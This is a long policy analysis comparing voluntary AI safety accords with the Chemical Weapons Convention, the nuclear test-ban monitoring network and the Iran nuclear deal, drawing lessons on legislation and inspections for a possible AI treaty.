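| Accord: external audit and board oversight | Companies | No auditor, or findings that the board ignores | The company, its board and the auditor |
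| Accord: regular meetings on standards | Companies | No meetings or no standards | The companies, and the public if they publish |

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, offers a stricter test in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official explains that any agreement CFIUS makes with a company to reduce such a risk must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" put the four layers in place. A CFIUS lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that such a sentence was false. The companies use "will" only for their promise to meet regularly.

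The accord also does badly on the rest of the test. It names no agency to monitor the companies and sets no penalties. It does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must examine, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. Mondaq observes that an evaluator hired and paid by the company is in a different position from one appointed by a public body. If China asked whether an American laboratory had passed its audit, Washington might have to rely on the laboratory's word.

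Political commitments fail the test of enforceability almost by definition. CFIUS can insist on "shall" because a statute backs it, whereas a government that signs a voluntary declaration has chosen to do without one. The test is more useful for distinguishing weak commitments from slightly stronger ones. By that standard, the planned Paris repository is the best of these promises, because any reader could see whether a company had filed an assessment of its latest model. However, there is no filing deadline, so a company that hasn't filed would never be officially late.

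### Starting early, or putting off the law

Speed is the main argument for commitments of this kind. The US–China working group first met five weeks after China announced in September that the two countries would finish a military crisis memorandum. The Council of Europe's convention, by comparison, had one ratification after two years. Working contacts may also outlast the goodwill between two presidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, describes the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

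Another benefit of the talks depends less on goodwill. A government that has to send experts to a dialogue must first decide which agency speaks for it, and Asia Society hopes the talks will push both governments to do so. It expects that technical exchanges, political oversight and some narrow confidence-building measures will take at least one to two years of work to come together.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that such statements do not replace regulation and "will never work" without regulators to follow up. The former CFIUS official says the White House accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities.

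A voluntary promise could also make a binding one less likely, if politicians can point to it as action already taken. The evidence for this is thin. In 2023 Biden secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and three years later Trump obtained another voluntary set, which the former official described as less detailed. But the accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company that has already paid for outside audits may well object less to a law requiring them, and may even prefer one that imposes the same expense on its competitors.

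The most relevant evidence is the failure of the Geneva channel. Asia Society attributes that failure mainly to the channel being staffed by diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models. If that is right, better staffing could make a new dialogue last longer without any new law. But the American agencies with the technical skill still lack authority over those models, and an executive order can give them only as much as existing statutes allow.

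### Where each track would need a statute

The incident channel would reach that point once the two governments wanted every serious incident reported, including those that companies would rather hide. The United States would then probably need an act of Congress requiring companies to tell the government first. China might not need a new law, because its ministries already regulate AI services extensively by administrative rule. China could therefore be ready to carry out its side of the agreement while the United States was still waiting for Congress to vote.

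Compulsory testing before release would also probably require an act of Congress. The President already has some power over AI companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and it tightened the chip restrictions under its existing authority. But rules on who may obtain a model or a chip are a poor substitute for a power to test every model, especially one that a company keeps for its own use.

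The President can act alone on military AI, but a successor can reverse the order just as easily. A statute would be harder to undo. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces. Neither had passed when Frudd wrote in November. If they passed, Beijing could confirm that legal milestone from public records, but it still could not see what happened inside an American command centre.

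The Paris Call's stated aims would require legislation. Its signatories urge governments to create legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages", and in most of the six countries a parliament would have to write the rules on who pays. Compulsory outside testing would need similar authority. The White House accord could be codified in law, a possibility its signatories mention. Congress could require the audits and direct a regulator to set standards for auditors' independence, testing methods and reporting.

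Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Some in Congress want much stricter regulation. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that it could not wait until 2027.

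## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a treaty in force before its national laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into private chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, before many of its parties had the laws they needed to carry it out. The United States was one of these parties, and for three years inspectors could visit its military sites but could not inspect its chemical companies. In 2025 about a third of all parties still had incomplete legislation or none.

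### What the treaty requires

Article VII of the convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Each party must pass criminal laws to that effect and apply them to its own nationals abroad. It must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with the treaty's organisation and the other parties, and give notice of it when the treaty enters into force for that party. Each party must also report the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The duty to pass the laws arguably begins when the treaty enters into force for the party, but the article sets no separate date for them, so a slow government never visibly misses a deadline.

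The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections. Article VI, quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), requires parties to send it annual declarations of relevant chemicals and facilities. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have few or no permitted uses, while Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which industry makes in bulk. Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is used in inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. A company that makes enough of it reports to its government, the government reports to the OPCW, and inspectors may then visit the plant to check whether it matches the declaration.

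Inspections of private data centres would probably work in much the same way. A cloud company would declare its AI chips to its own government, which would pass the figures to an international body. This system would have the same weakness, because a government cannot pass on figures it has no legal power to demand.

### Three years without American companies

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The convention entered into force five days later, too soon for Congress to pass a statute first. Leklem (1998) reports in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* that the Senate passed a version of the implementing bill in May 1997. The House of Representatives waited until November, then attached it to an unrelated bill imposing sanctions on Russian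 firms that had helped Iran's missile programme.

President Bill Clinton vetoed the whole package on 23 June 1998 because he opposed the sanctions. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation*, Clinton (1998) admitted that the United States had "not yet fully carried out its obligations" and asked for the chemical weapons provisions as a separate bill. Congress enacted those provisions in October.

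When the act passed in 1998, companies still had no rules to follow. An executive order in June 1999 told agencies to write regulations, and the Commerce Department issued its final rules on 30 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The Federal Register notice (1999) cites the 1998 act as the source of the government's power to require private companies to make declarations and give access. The first industry inspection took place in May 2000. The act therefore passed about halfway through the delay, and a foreign government that had treated its passage as the end of the legislative gap would have been 19 months early.

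In the meantime, Leklem reports, inspectors carried out about 60 inspections at American sites in the first year, including first visits to 35 military or government-related facilities. They also kept continuous watch at three Army sites for destroying chemical weapons. None of this required new powers over private companies. But the declaration the United States filed in May 1997 left out commercial facilities, so the OPCW had no American industry data to check.

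Diplomats called this breach "technical non-compliance". Other countries were also behind. After a year, only 78 of the 108 parties had filed declarations, and nearly half of those were late. Even so, José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, told Leklem that everybody expected the United States to set the example and that there was "a limit to this tolerance". The American delay reportedly led several countries to resist pressure to speed up their own ratifications. The United States also suspected that Iran, which had filed no declaration, had a stockpile, and that India had left nerve agent work out of its declaration, but its own breach made it harder to challenge either country.

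The OPCW had planned industry inspections in the United States for 1999. When it became clear that they would not happen, it moved some of them to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits, according to the Arms Control Association. BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), a press release from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, reports that by May 2000 inspectors had made more than 300 visits to industrial sites outside the United States. Some of these were to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. According to the same release, 84 American sites handling the more sensitive chemicals were by then open to inspection.

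Even then, a shortage of staff and money slowed the work. The Commerce Department planned to host fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, with only one team at a time and at least a week between inspections. By September 2002 it had hosted 35, according to Goldman, an official at the department.

Early access to government sites would be less useful in an AI agreement than it was under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Army owned the American chemical stockpile, so inspectors could watch the most dangerous material from the first year, even without a law on private plants. But companies own most of the computers that train the largest AI models, so a President who opened only federal computing sites would leave out most of what other governments wanted to see.

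### What the implementing act took back

The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) finally gave inspectors access but also limited it. Section 307 lets the President refuse any facility inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The treaty does not allow a party to refuse a challenge inspection, which another party can request when it suspects cheating. A draft treaty on superintelligence would also use challenge inspections. Section 304 forbids anyone to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

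Leklem counted a third restriction in the bill, a limit of one inspection a year at certain plants where the treaty allows two. The final act includes a similar limit among the conditions for a warrant, so it matters only when an owner refuses consent.

Supporters of the treaty called the first two provisions "treaty-breaking" and lobbied to change them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Congress had wanted to protect national security and commercial secrets. The ban on exporting samples is easier to defend, because a sample can reveal how a company makes its product. But the ban also makes other parties rely on analysis done in the inspected country.

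Clinton administration officials disliked the restrictions but told Leklem that none was a "treaty buster", since the government was unlikely ever to use them. This is only partly reassuring, because the power to refuse an inspection is still in the U.S. Code. A government that suspected the United States of a violation would have to consider that the President could refuse its request under American law. Any other party could also pass the same exception and cite the American one.

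Other safeguards in the act restrict inspectors much less. A Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent must accompany every team. The act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, so companies need not fear that a treaty visit will lead to an unrelated fine. Inspectors may not look at pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2008) later said that its industry inspections had caused no reported loss of confidential business information. AI companies would probably ask for similar terms before letting foreign inspectors near their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

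### Warrants for private sites

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts apply it to business premises as well as homes. Critics objected that the convention's inspectors would search for evidence of a crime without needing a judge's approval. The Senate responded with the last of its 28 conditions for ratification. Under it, Clinton (1997) certified that the government would obtain a criminal search warrant before any challenge inspection conducted without the owner's consent.

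The 1998 act set out a procedure for meeting the condition. The government must first ask the owner for consent to an inspection, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government cannot require a company to give up its constitutional rights in return for a federal contract. If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the type of inspection.

For a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. Officials must show that the convention is in force for the United States, that the site must report and is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed method. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 plants at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. If the application is in order, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

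A challenge inspection without consent needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Officials have to give the judge evidence that someone has broken or is breaking the law, along with the requesting country's reasons. The treaty's verification annex lets a party take account of its constitutional rules on searches, so the warrant requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention than the President's veto is. But the requirement could still stop an inspection if, for example, the requesting country had only a satellite photograph and an informant it was unwilling to expose, and an American judge found that insufficient.

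Once an inspection has legal authority, obstructing it is an offence. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 a day, and a knowing violation can bring a year in prison. The fine would do little to deter a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its managers.

The routine procedure would transfer fairly well to data centres. If a statute required companies to register every site above a certain size, and an international body picked sites from the register at random, officials could get a warrant without accusing anybody. For an undeclared data centre, which would not be on the register, officials would likely need probable cause to enter without the owner's consent, so their powers would be weakest where concealment was most likely.

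### How the OPCW tracks national laws

No treaty body yet compares national laws with the Council of Europe's AI convention. The OPCW has done this for chemical weapons for many years. Each spring it sends every party a questionnaire, and each summer it compiles the answers. Its present list of "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no industry to declare, dates from 2013. The list covers:

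- definitions that match the treaty's
- controls on listed and other toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the criminal law to nationals abroad
- a legal basis for regulations
- a National Authority

Countries with chemical weapons or declarable industry need more, including laws that guarantee inspectors access and protect confidential information.

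According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 parties had legislation covering all the initial measures on 31 July 2025, and 36 had legislation covering some of them. The other 27 had reported no law or had sent no information. In 2013 the figures were 107, 35 and 47.

| Measure | Parties reporting full coverage, 2013 | Parties reporting full coverage, 2025 |
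|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law that reaches nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Inspectors' access to facilities | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

By contrast, 192 parties had named a National Authority, which often takes no new law, and only Somalia had not.

National laws also fall behind when the treaty changes. Additions to Schedule 1 took effect for every party in June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm that only 82 parties had applied them in national law. Some countries' laws refer directly to the treaty's list, while others copy the list into a statute or regulation, which officials or legislators may then have to amend. An AI treaty would face the same problem whenever its parties lowered the threshold above which a training run needs a licence. National laws that referred to "the threshold set by the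 treaty" could keep up without another vote, if the country's constitution allows that kind of reference.

The OPCW helps governments that are behind on passing their national laws. In the year to July 2025, its lawyers reviewed drafts or existing laws from six countries. It also arranged discussions on five new partnerships between National Authorities, and brought four decision-makers from one country to hear why their bill mattered. It publishes a checklist for legislators as well. Progress has still been slow. Of the 27 parties with no law on record, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, but the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again.

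### What the count proves

The count depends on what governments report about themselves. In 2025 the OPCW received 136 replies, including only nine from the 27 parties without a law, and it generally left the status of parties that did not reply unchanged. The OPCW questions inconsistent answers, and 159 parties have sent it the text of at least some of their measures, so falsely claiming to have a law would be risky. But the total can also rise when a government documents its existing laws better. The OPCW moved the Philippines and Samoa into the full group after reviewing their latest submissions and what it knew of their laws, though neither had necessarily just passed one.

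A complete law is also weak evidence of how the government itself behaves. Russia and Sudan are both in the full group. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and called on Sudan to investigate allegations of chemical weapons use there, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. A law that forbids citizens to make nerve agents does not restrain an army whose commanders also control the prosecutors. Similarly, a law that required licences for companies' AI training runs might reveal nothing about military training runs.

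The group with no legislation is just as mixed. It includes Syria, whose former government used chemical weapons in its civil war, and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand people. The lack of a law is little evidence that Tuvalu is hiding chemical weapons, but it matters in both countries because neither has reported a law under which it could prosecute someone for making them there.

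The figure of 130 also does not measure access for inspectors, because access is not one of the initial measures. The United States counts as having complete legislation even though its President can turn inspectors away. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) treats these laws as a baseline and expects further action. The U.S. Senate (1997) set a stricter standard when it approved the treaty. It wanted other countries' compliance "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". The United States then failed to meet that standard for three years.

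Evidence of performance has to come from declarations and inspections. The OPCW tracks which parties have filed their annual declarations, separately from how many have passed laws, and inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant. This work costs money every year. In November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that parties had not paid about a quarter of that year's budget and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

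## The nuclear test ban: monitoring that runs before the treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it is still not in force. Even so, its signatories have been building and running a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests since 1997, whereas international inspectors of chemical plants could start work only after their treaty took effect.

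### Forty-four countries with a veto

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva later tried to ban those tests too. The Conference works by consensus, which the talks had not reached when they ended in August 1996. The UN General Assembly then adopted the new treaty by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons.

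The treaty will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear technology when the treaty was negotiated, and any one of them can hold up the treaty. This rule means that no listed state has to give up testing while a listed rival remains free to test. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, needs only five ratifications.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to a fact sheet from CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the monitoring network. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

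The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. According to the Arabic-language news site Alnilin, the Senate cited the need to keep the American arsenal reliable and the limits of the treaty's verification system. Work on the treaty's monitoring network had begun only two years earlier, so the senators were judging a system that barely existed. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, and Russia withdrew its own ratification to match the American position, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

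A nuclear test would be a signatory's most obvious breach of its duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. But the American statement arguably comes close to ending that duty for the United States, and the three states that never signed don't have it.

In practice the ban depends mostly on national moratoriums, which a leader can end at any time. In late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together. The treaty would still need six more ratifications to enter into force.

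### A commission created by resolution

The signatories set up the monitoring through a decision separate from the treaty. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which they adopted on 19 November, created a temporary commission to prepare for the permanent organisation and then hand over to it. People usually call the commission by the permanent organisation's name, CTBTO. The resolution gave it the standing of an international organisation, with authority to make agreements, and the task of developing, testing and provisionally operating the monitoring network. The resolution did not bring the ban itself into effect early.

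Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the Commission and owes annual dues on the United Nations scale, whether or not it has ratified. A member that has not paid in full within 365 days of being billed loses its vote, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't agree after a 24-hour delay, two-thirds of those voting can settle a matter of substance, so one reluctant government can't block the preparations, even though it can block the treaty itself.

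*First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that members suspended their first session on 22 November because they could not agree on a budget, a structure or staff. They later agreed on a budget, with $8.21 million for the monitoring network, and a working group planned surveys of 55 station sites for 1997, according to an early CTBTO document. The organisation now has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

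Under the resolution, the Commission also helps signatories exchange information about their national laws for implementing the treaty, and advises signatories that ask for help with those laws or with ratification.

### Stations, agreements and data

The full network will have 337 facilities, made up of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. In February 2026, 307 of them were certified, meaning that they met the Commission's technical specifications. The stations use four technologies:

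- seismic stations record shock waves in the ground
- hydroacoustic stations record sound waves in the oceans
- infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear
- radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases

The host country owns and operates each station under rules set by the treaty and the Commission. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* describes the contracts that govern this work before the treaty enters into force. In them, the host government promises to run the station, send its data to Vienna and let the Commission's staff visit. It also grants the staff the legal privileges they need and helps import equipment.

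These agreements can also have a legislative gap between signature and entry into force. The Czech Republic signed one in November 2002, but the CTBTO noted at the time that the agreement would take effect only when the government confirmed that it had met its national requirements. That took 14 months. Canada's agreement took effect the day it was signed in 1998. Israel's took more than nine years, and Sri Lanka's, signed in 2000, is still not in force.

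By 2026, 42 host states had agreements in force and nine more had signed them. Together these countries host about 61% of the planned facilities, but 91% of all planned facilities are certified. At least roughly 100 certified facilities must therefore be in countries that have not signed an agreement, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The Commission has also had lighter instruments available. CTBTO's *Annex 5, Model arrangement* (1998) offered governments a model for work on stations that could take the form of an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding.

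A facility agreement is separate from the treaty, so it can also stay in force when a state changes its policy on ratification. Russia's agreement has been in force since December 2006. Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia was still running its 32 facilities and sending their data, three years after it revoked its ratification.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre at the Commission's headquarters in Vienna. Staff there analyse the data and share both the raw data and their analysis with every signatory, including the United States and China, which have not ratified the treaty. Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, signatories receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. A government that distrusts the Centre's analysis can use the raw data to do its own.

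### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea has never signed the treaty and had no obligation to help anyone monitor its tests, but the network detected all six. The yields below are estimates from Yao and colleagues (2018), as tabulated in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The detection details come mainly from CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests*.

| Date | Estimated yield (thousands of tonnes of TNT) | What the network recorded |
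|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.48 | Detected by an unfinished network |
| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 | More than 60 seismic stations, with about 75% of the network running |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 | 94 seismic and two infrasound stations; radioactive xenon later |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 | Detected |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 | 25 seismic stations at first; more than 100 stations in the later analysis |
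| 3 September 2017 | 109.4 | More than 100 facilities; magnitude 6.1 |

The yields are much less certain than the detections. The estimate for 2017 has a margin of nearly 49,000 tonnes either way.

In 2013 the Commission's members had data on North Korea's nuclear test before the country announced it. They received data on the September 2016 test immediately, and CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* records that staff briefed them at 10:30 that morning in Vienna, eight hours after the explosion.

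Shock waves can show that an explosion occurred but cannot prove that it was nuclear. North Korea's 2017 test was by far the largest of its six, but CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explained that analysts could classify the explosion as nuclear only once they found radioactivity in the air. After the 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test and drift across borders. If the rock traps the gas, analysts may never get this confirmation.

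### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) said all signatories read it that way. The monitoring network is designed for larger explosions. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, puts its lower limit at the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. A state could therefore break the ban with a smaller test that the network might record but could not identify as nuclear.

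On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO, responded the same day that the organisation's monitoring network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

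Eleven days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He placed the event near China's Lop Nur test site. A second statement by Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that station PS23 in Kazakhstan recorded them. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that from these data alone "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

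China denied the allegation, and its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement in support, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement undermines the American claim to have identified a test, but it doesn't clear China, because a small enough explosion wouldn't have matched the pattern either. IPPNW goes too far when it writes that all signatories are complying with the treaty, because the network's data can't confirm that.

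By the second statement, the network had narrowed the dispute to the cause of two small tremors at a known time and place. Both governments belong to the Commission, and neither disputed its credibility. The United States is also trying to improve its own detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, which is set off in a large underground space so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

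### What has to wait for entry into force

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could first have asked China to explain the event, and China would have had 48 hours to reply, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States could also have requested an on-site inspection, which the organisation's Executive Council would have had to approve. Inspectors would have needed to go soon after the event. Aftershocks die away and the most telling radioactive gases decay within weeks or months, so inspectors would have had much less to find by February 2026.

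None of these steps is available today, but the Commission can prepare for inspections. The 1996 resolution makes it responsible for writing the manual, training inspectors and testing their equipment. From 10 October to 20 November 2026 it held a full-scale rehearsal in Namibia with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Participants played the inspectors, the inspected state and the countries that had asked for the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts took part and that planning on paper could never have anticipated everything.

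### What an AI treaty could copy

The test ban's sensors would be of little use for AI. A nuclear explosion sends shock waves, and sometimes gas, across borders, so stations in other countries could detect tests by a government that refused to cooperate. A training run sends out no comparable signal, even if the data centre is visible from outside, so sensors would often have to be inside the building. A state that stayed outside an AI treaty could therefore hide far more of its AI training than North Korea could hide of its nuclear testing.

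The test ban's institutional design transfers better to AI. Governments that signed an AI treaty could create a preparatory commission by resolution within weeks, as the test ban's signatories did. Its staff could write inspection manuals, test equipment for counting chips and train inspectors at a mock data centre. The commission could also sign separate agreements with governments willing to open their own computing sites. Legislatures would still have some say, because many approve the money for dues and some would have to approve the site agreements.

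An AI treaty would probably achieve little without the United States and China, so its drafters might require both to ratify it before it enters into force. Each would then have a veto, but only two countries would have one, compared with 44 under the test ban. A two-thirds voting rule in the commission would let the technical work continue if either country hesitated to ratify.

Early monitoring could also weaken the incentive to ratify, since signatories of the test ban already receive the network's data and would gain mainly the right to request inspections. There is little evidence that this has stopped any state from ratifying. The US Senate gave other reasons for rejecting the treaty in 1999, when the network had hardly started. An AI commission could reserve some of its findings for states that had ratified, but a signatory awaiting its legislature's approval would then have less evidence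 of the other side's compliance to show legislators.

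## The Iran nuclear deal: inspections accepted before ratification

From January 2016 to February 2021, international inspectors had wide powers of access in Iran under the Additional Protocol, which Iran's parliament had never ratified. The protocol supplements a country's ordinary nuclear inspection agreement. Iran applied it provisionally as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, until parliament ended the arrangement with a single law. Iran let inspectors use the unratified text itself, whereas signatories of the test ban had based their monitoring on a separate resolution.

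The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran reached it on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also took part. It was a political commitment, so it needed no ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checked whether Iran was complying.

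### Stages opened by dates and by findings

EEAS's *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan as published by the EU's diplomatic service, divides the deal into five stages.

| Stage | Date | What would open it | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The end of negotiations | Governments endorse the deal and send it to the UN Security Council |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Council's endorsement | Legal and administrative preparations begin |
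| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | An IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed steps | First sanctions relief; the Protocol applies provisionally |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years from Adoption Day, or an earlier IAEA finding that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | More sanctions relief; Iran and the United States seek action from their legislatures |
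| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Ten years from Adoption Day, if the earlier UN sanctions had not returned | The Council closes the case |

Between Adoption Day and Implementation Day, governments prepared to lift sanctions. The plan called for the EU to adopt a regulation ending its nuclear sanctions and for the US President to waive the sanctions that Congress had written into law, with both measures taking effect only on Implementation Day.

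Iran, meanwhile, had to change its nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had filled the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete and removed all nuclear material from its underground plant at Fordow. At Natanz it had kept no more than 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and put the surplus in monitored storage. Iran had also made a baseline declaration of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, which inspectors counted and numbered. The report opened Implementation Day, and sanctions relief began the same day.

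The plan deferred both sides' legislative steps to Transition Day but made neither conditional on the other. The American administration would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end the sanctions statutes, and Iran's government would seek parliament's ratification of the Protocol. Each government promised only to "seek" a result, so a president whose bill failed in Congress would still have kept the promise.

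Until then, each side put off the step that would be hardest to reverse. The President waived the US sanctions laws but Congress did not repeal them, and Iran remained free to stop applying the Protocol. The governments that made the deal also left the hardest votes to their successors, since President Obama's term would end in January 2017.

### Two years of access, and what it established

Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. It lets inspectors check the nuclear material and facilities that Iran declares. The Additional Protocol gives them more information and access to more places, so they can also look for material and activities Iran has not declared. The Protocol allows a state to apply it provisionally.

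Iran had already signed the Protocol once, in December 2003, and applied it without ratification until February 2006. In November 2005, parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend voluntary steps if Iran's case went to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council the following February.

Parliament did not ratify the Protocol in 2015 either, but on 13 October it voted 161 to 59, with 13 abstentions, to let the government implement the deal "voluntarily", according to the Belfer Center's *Translation of Iranian legislation approving nuclear deal*. The law repealed the 2005 one but attached new conditions. If sanctions returned, the government had to end its voluntary cooperation and expand enrichment. Inspectors could enter military sites only case by case, with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Five days after the vote, Iran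 notified the agency that it would apply the Protocol provisionally from Implementation Day, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of NPT Safeguards & relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2015).

By 5 March 2018, inspectors had carried out more than 60 "complementary accesses", the visits the Protocol allows, and visited more than 190 buildings since Implementation Day. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, gave these figures at a press conference and said inspectors had been able to go everywhere they needed to. They were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice as much inspection work as in 2013, and had put about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment. Their cameras in Iran took about half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide.

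The deal itself, rather than the Protocol, provided for some of this monitoring, such as devices that measured enrichment continuously and daily access to Natanz on request. The 1974 agreement already gave inspectors a right to visit declared plants. The Protocol added the search for hidden work, which inspectors had not finished after two years. Amano told the agency's board that Iran was keeping its commitments under the deal but that evaluations of whether it had undeclared material were continuing, according to Iran Watch's *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments, Director General Amano Tells IAEA Board* (2018).

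### From the American withdrawal to the removal of the cameras

On 8 May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He did not need a vote in Congress or a finding that Iran had broken its promises.

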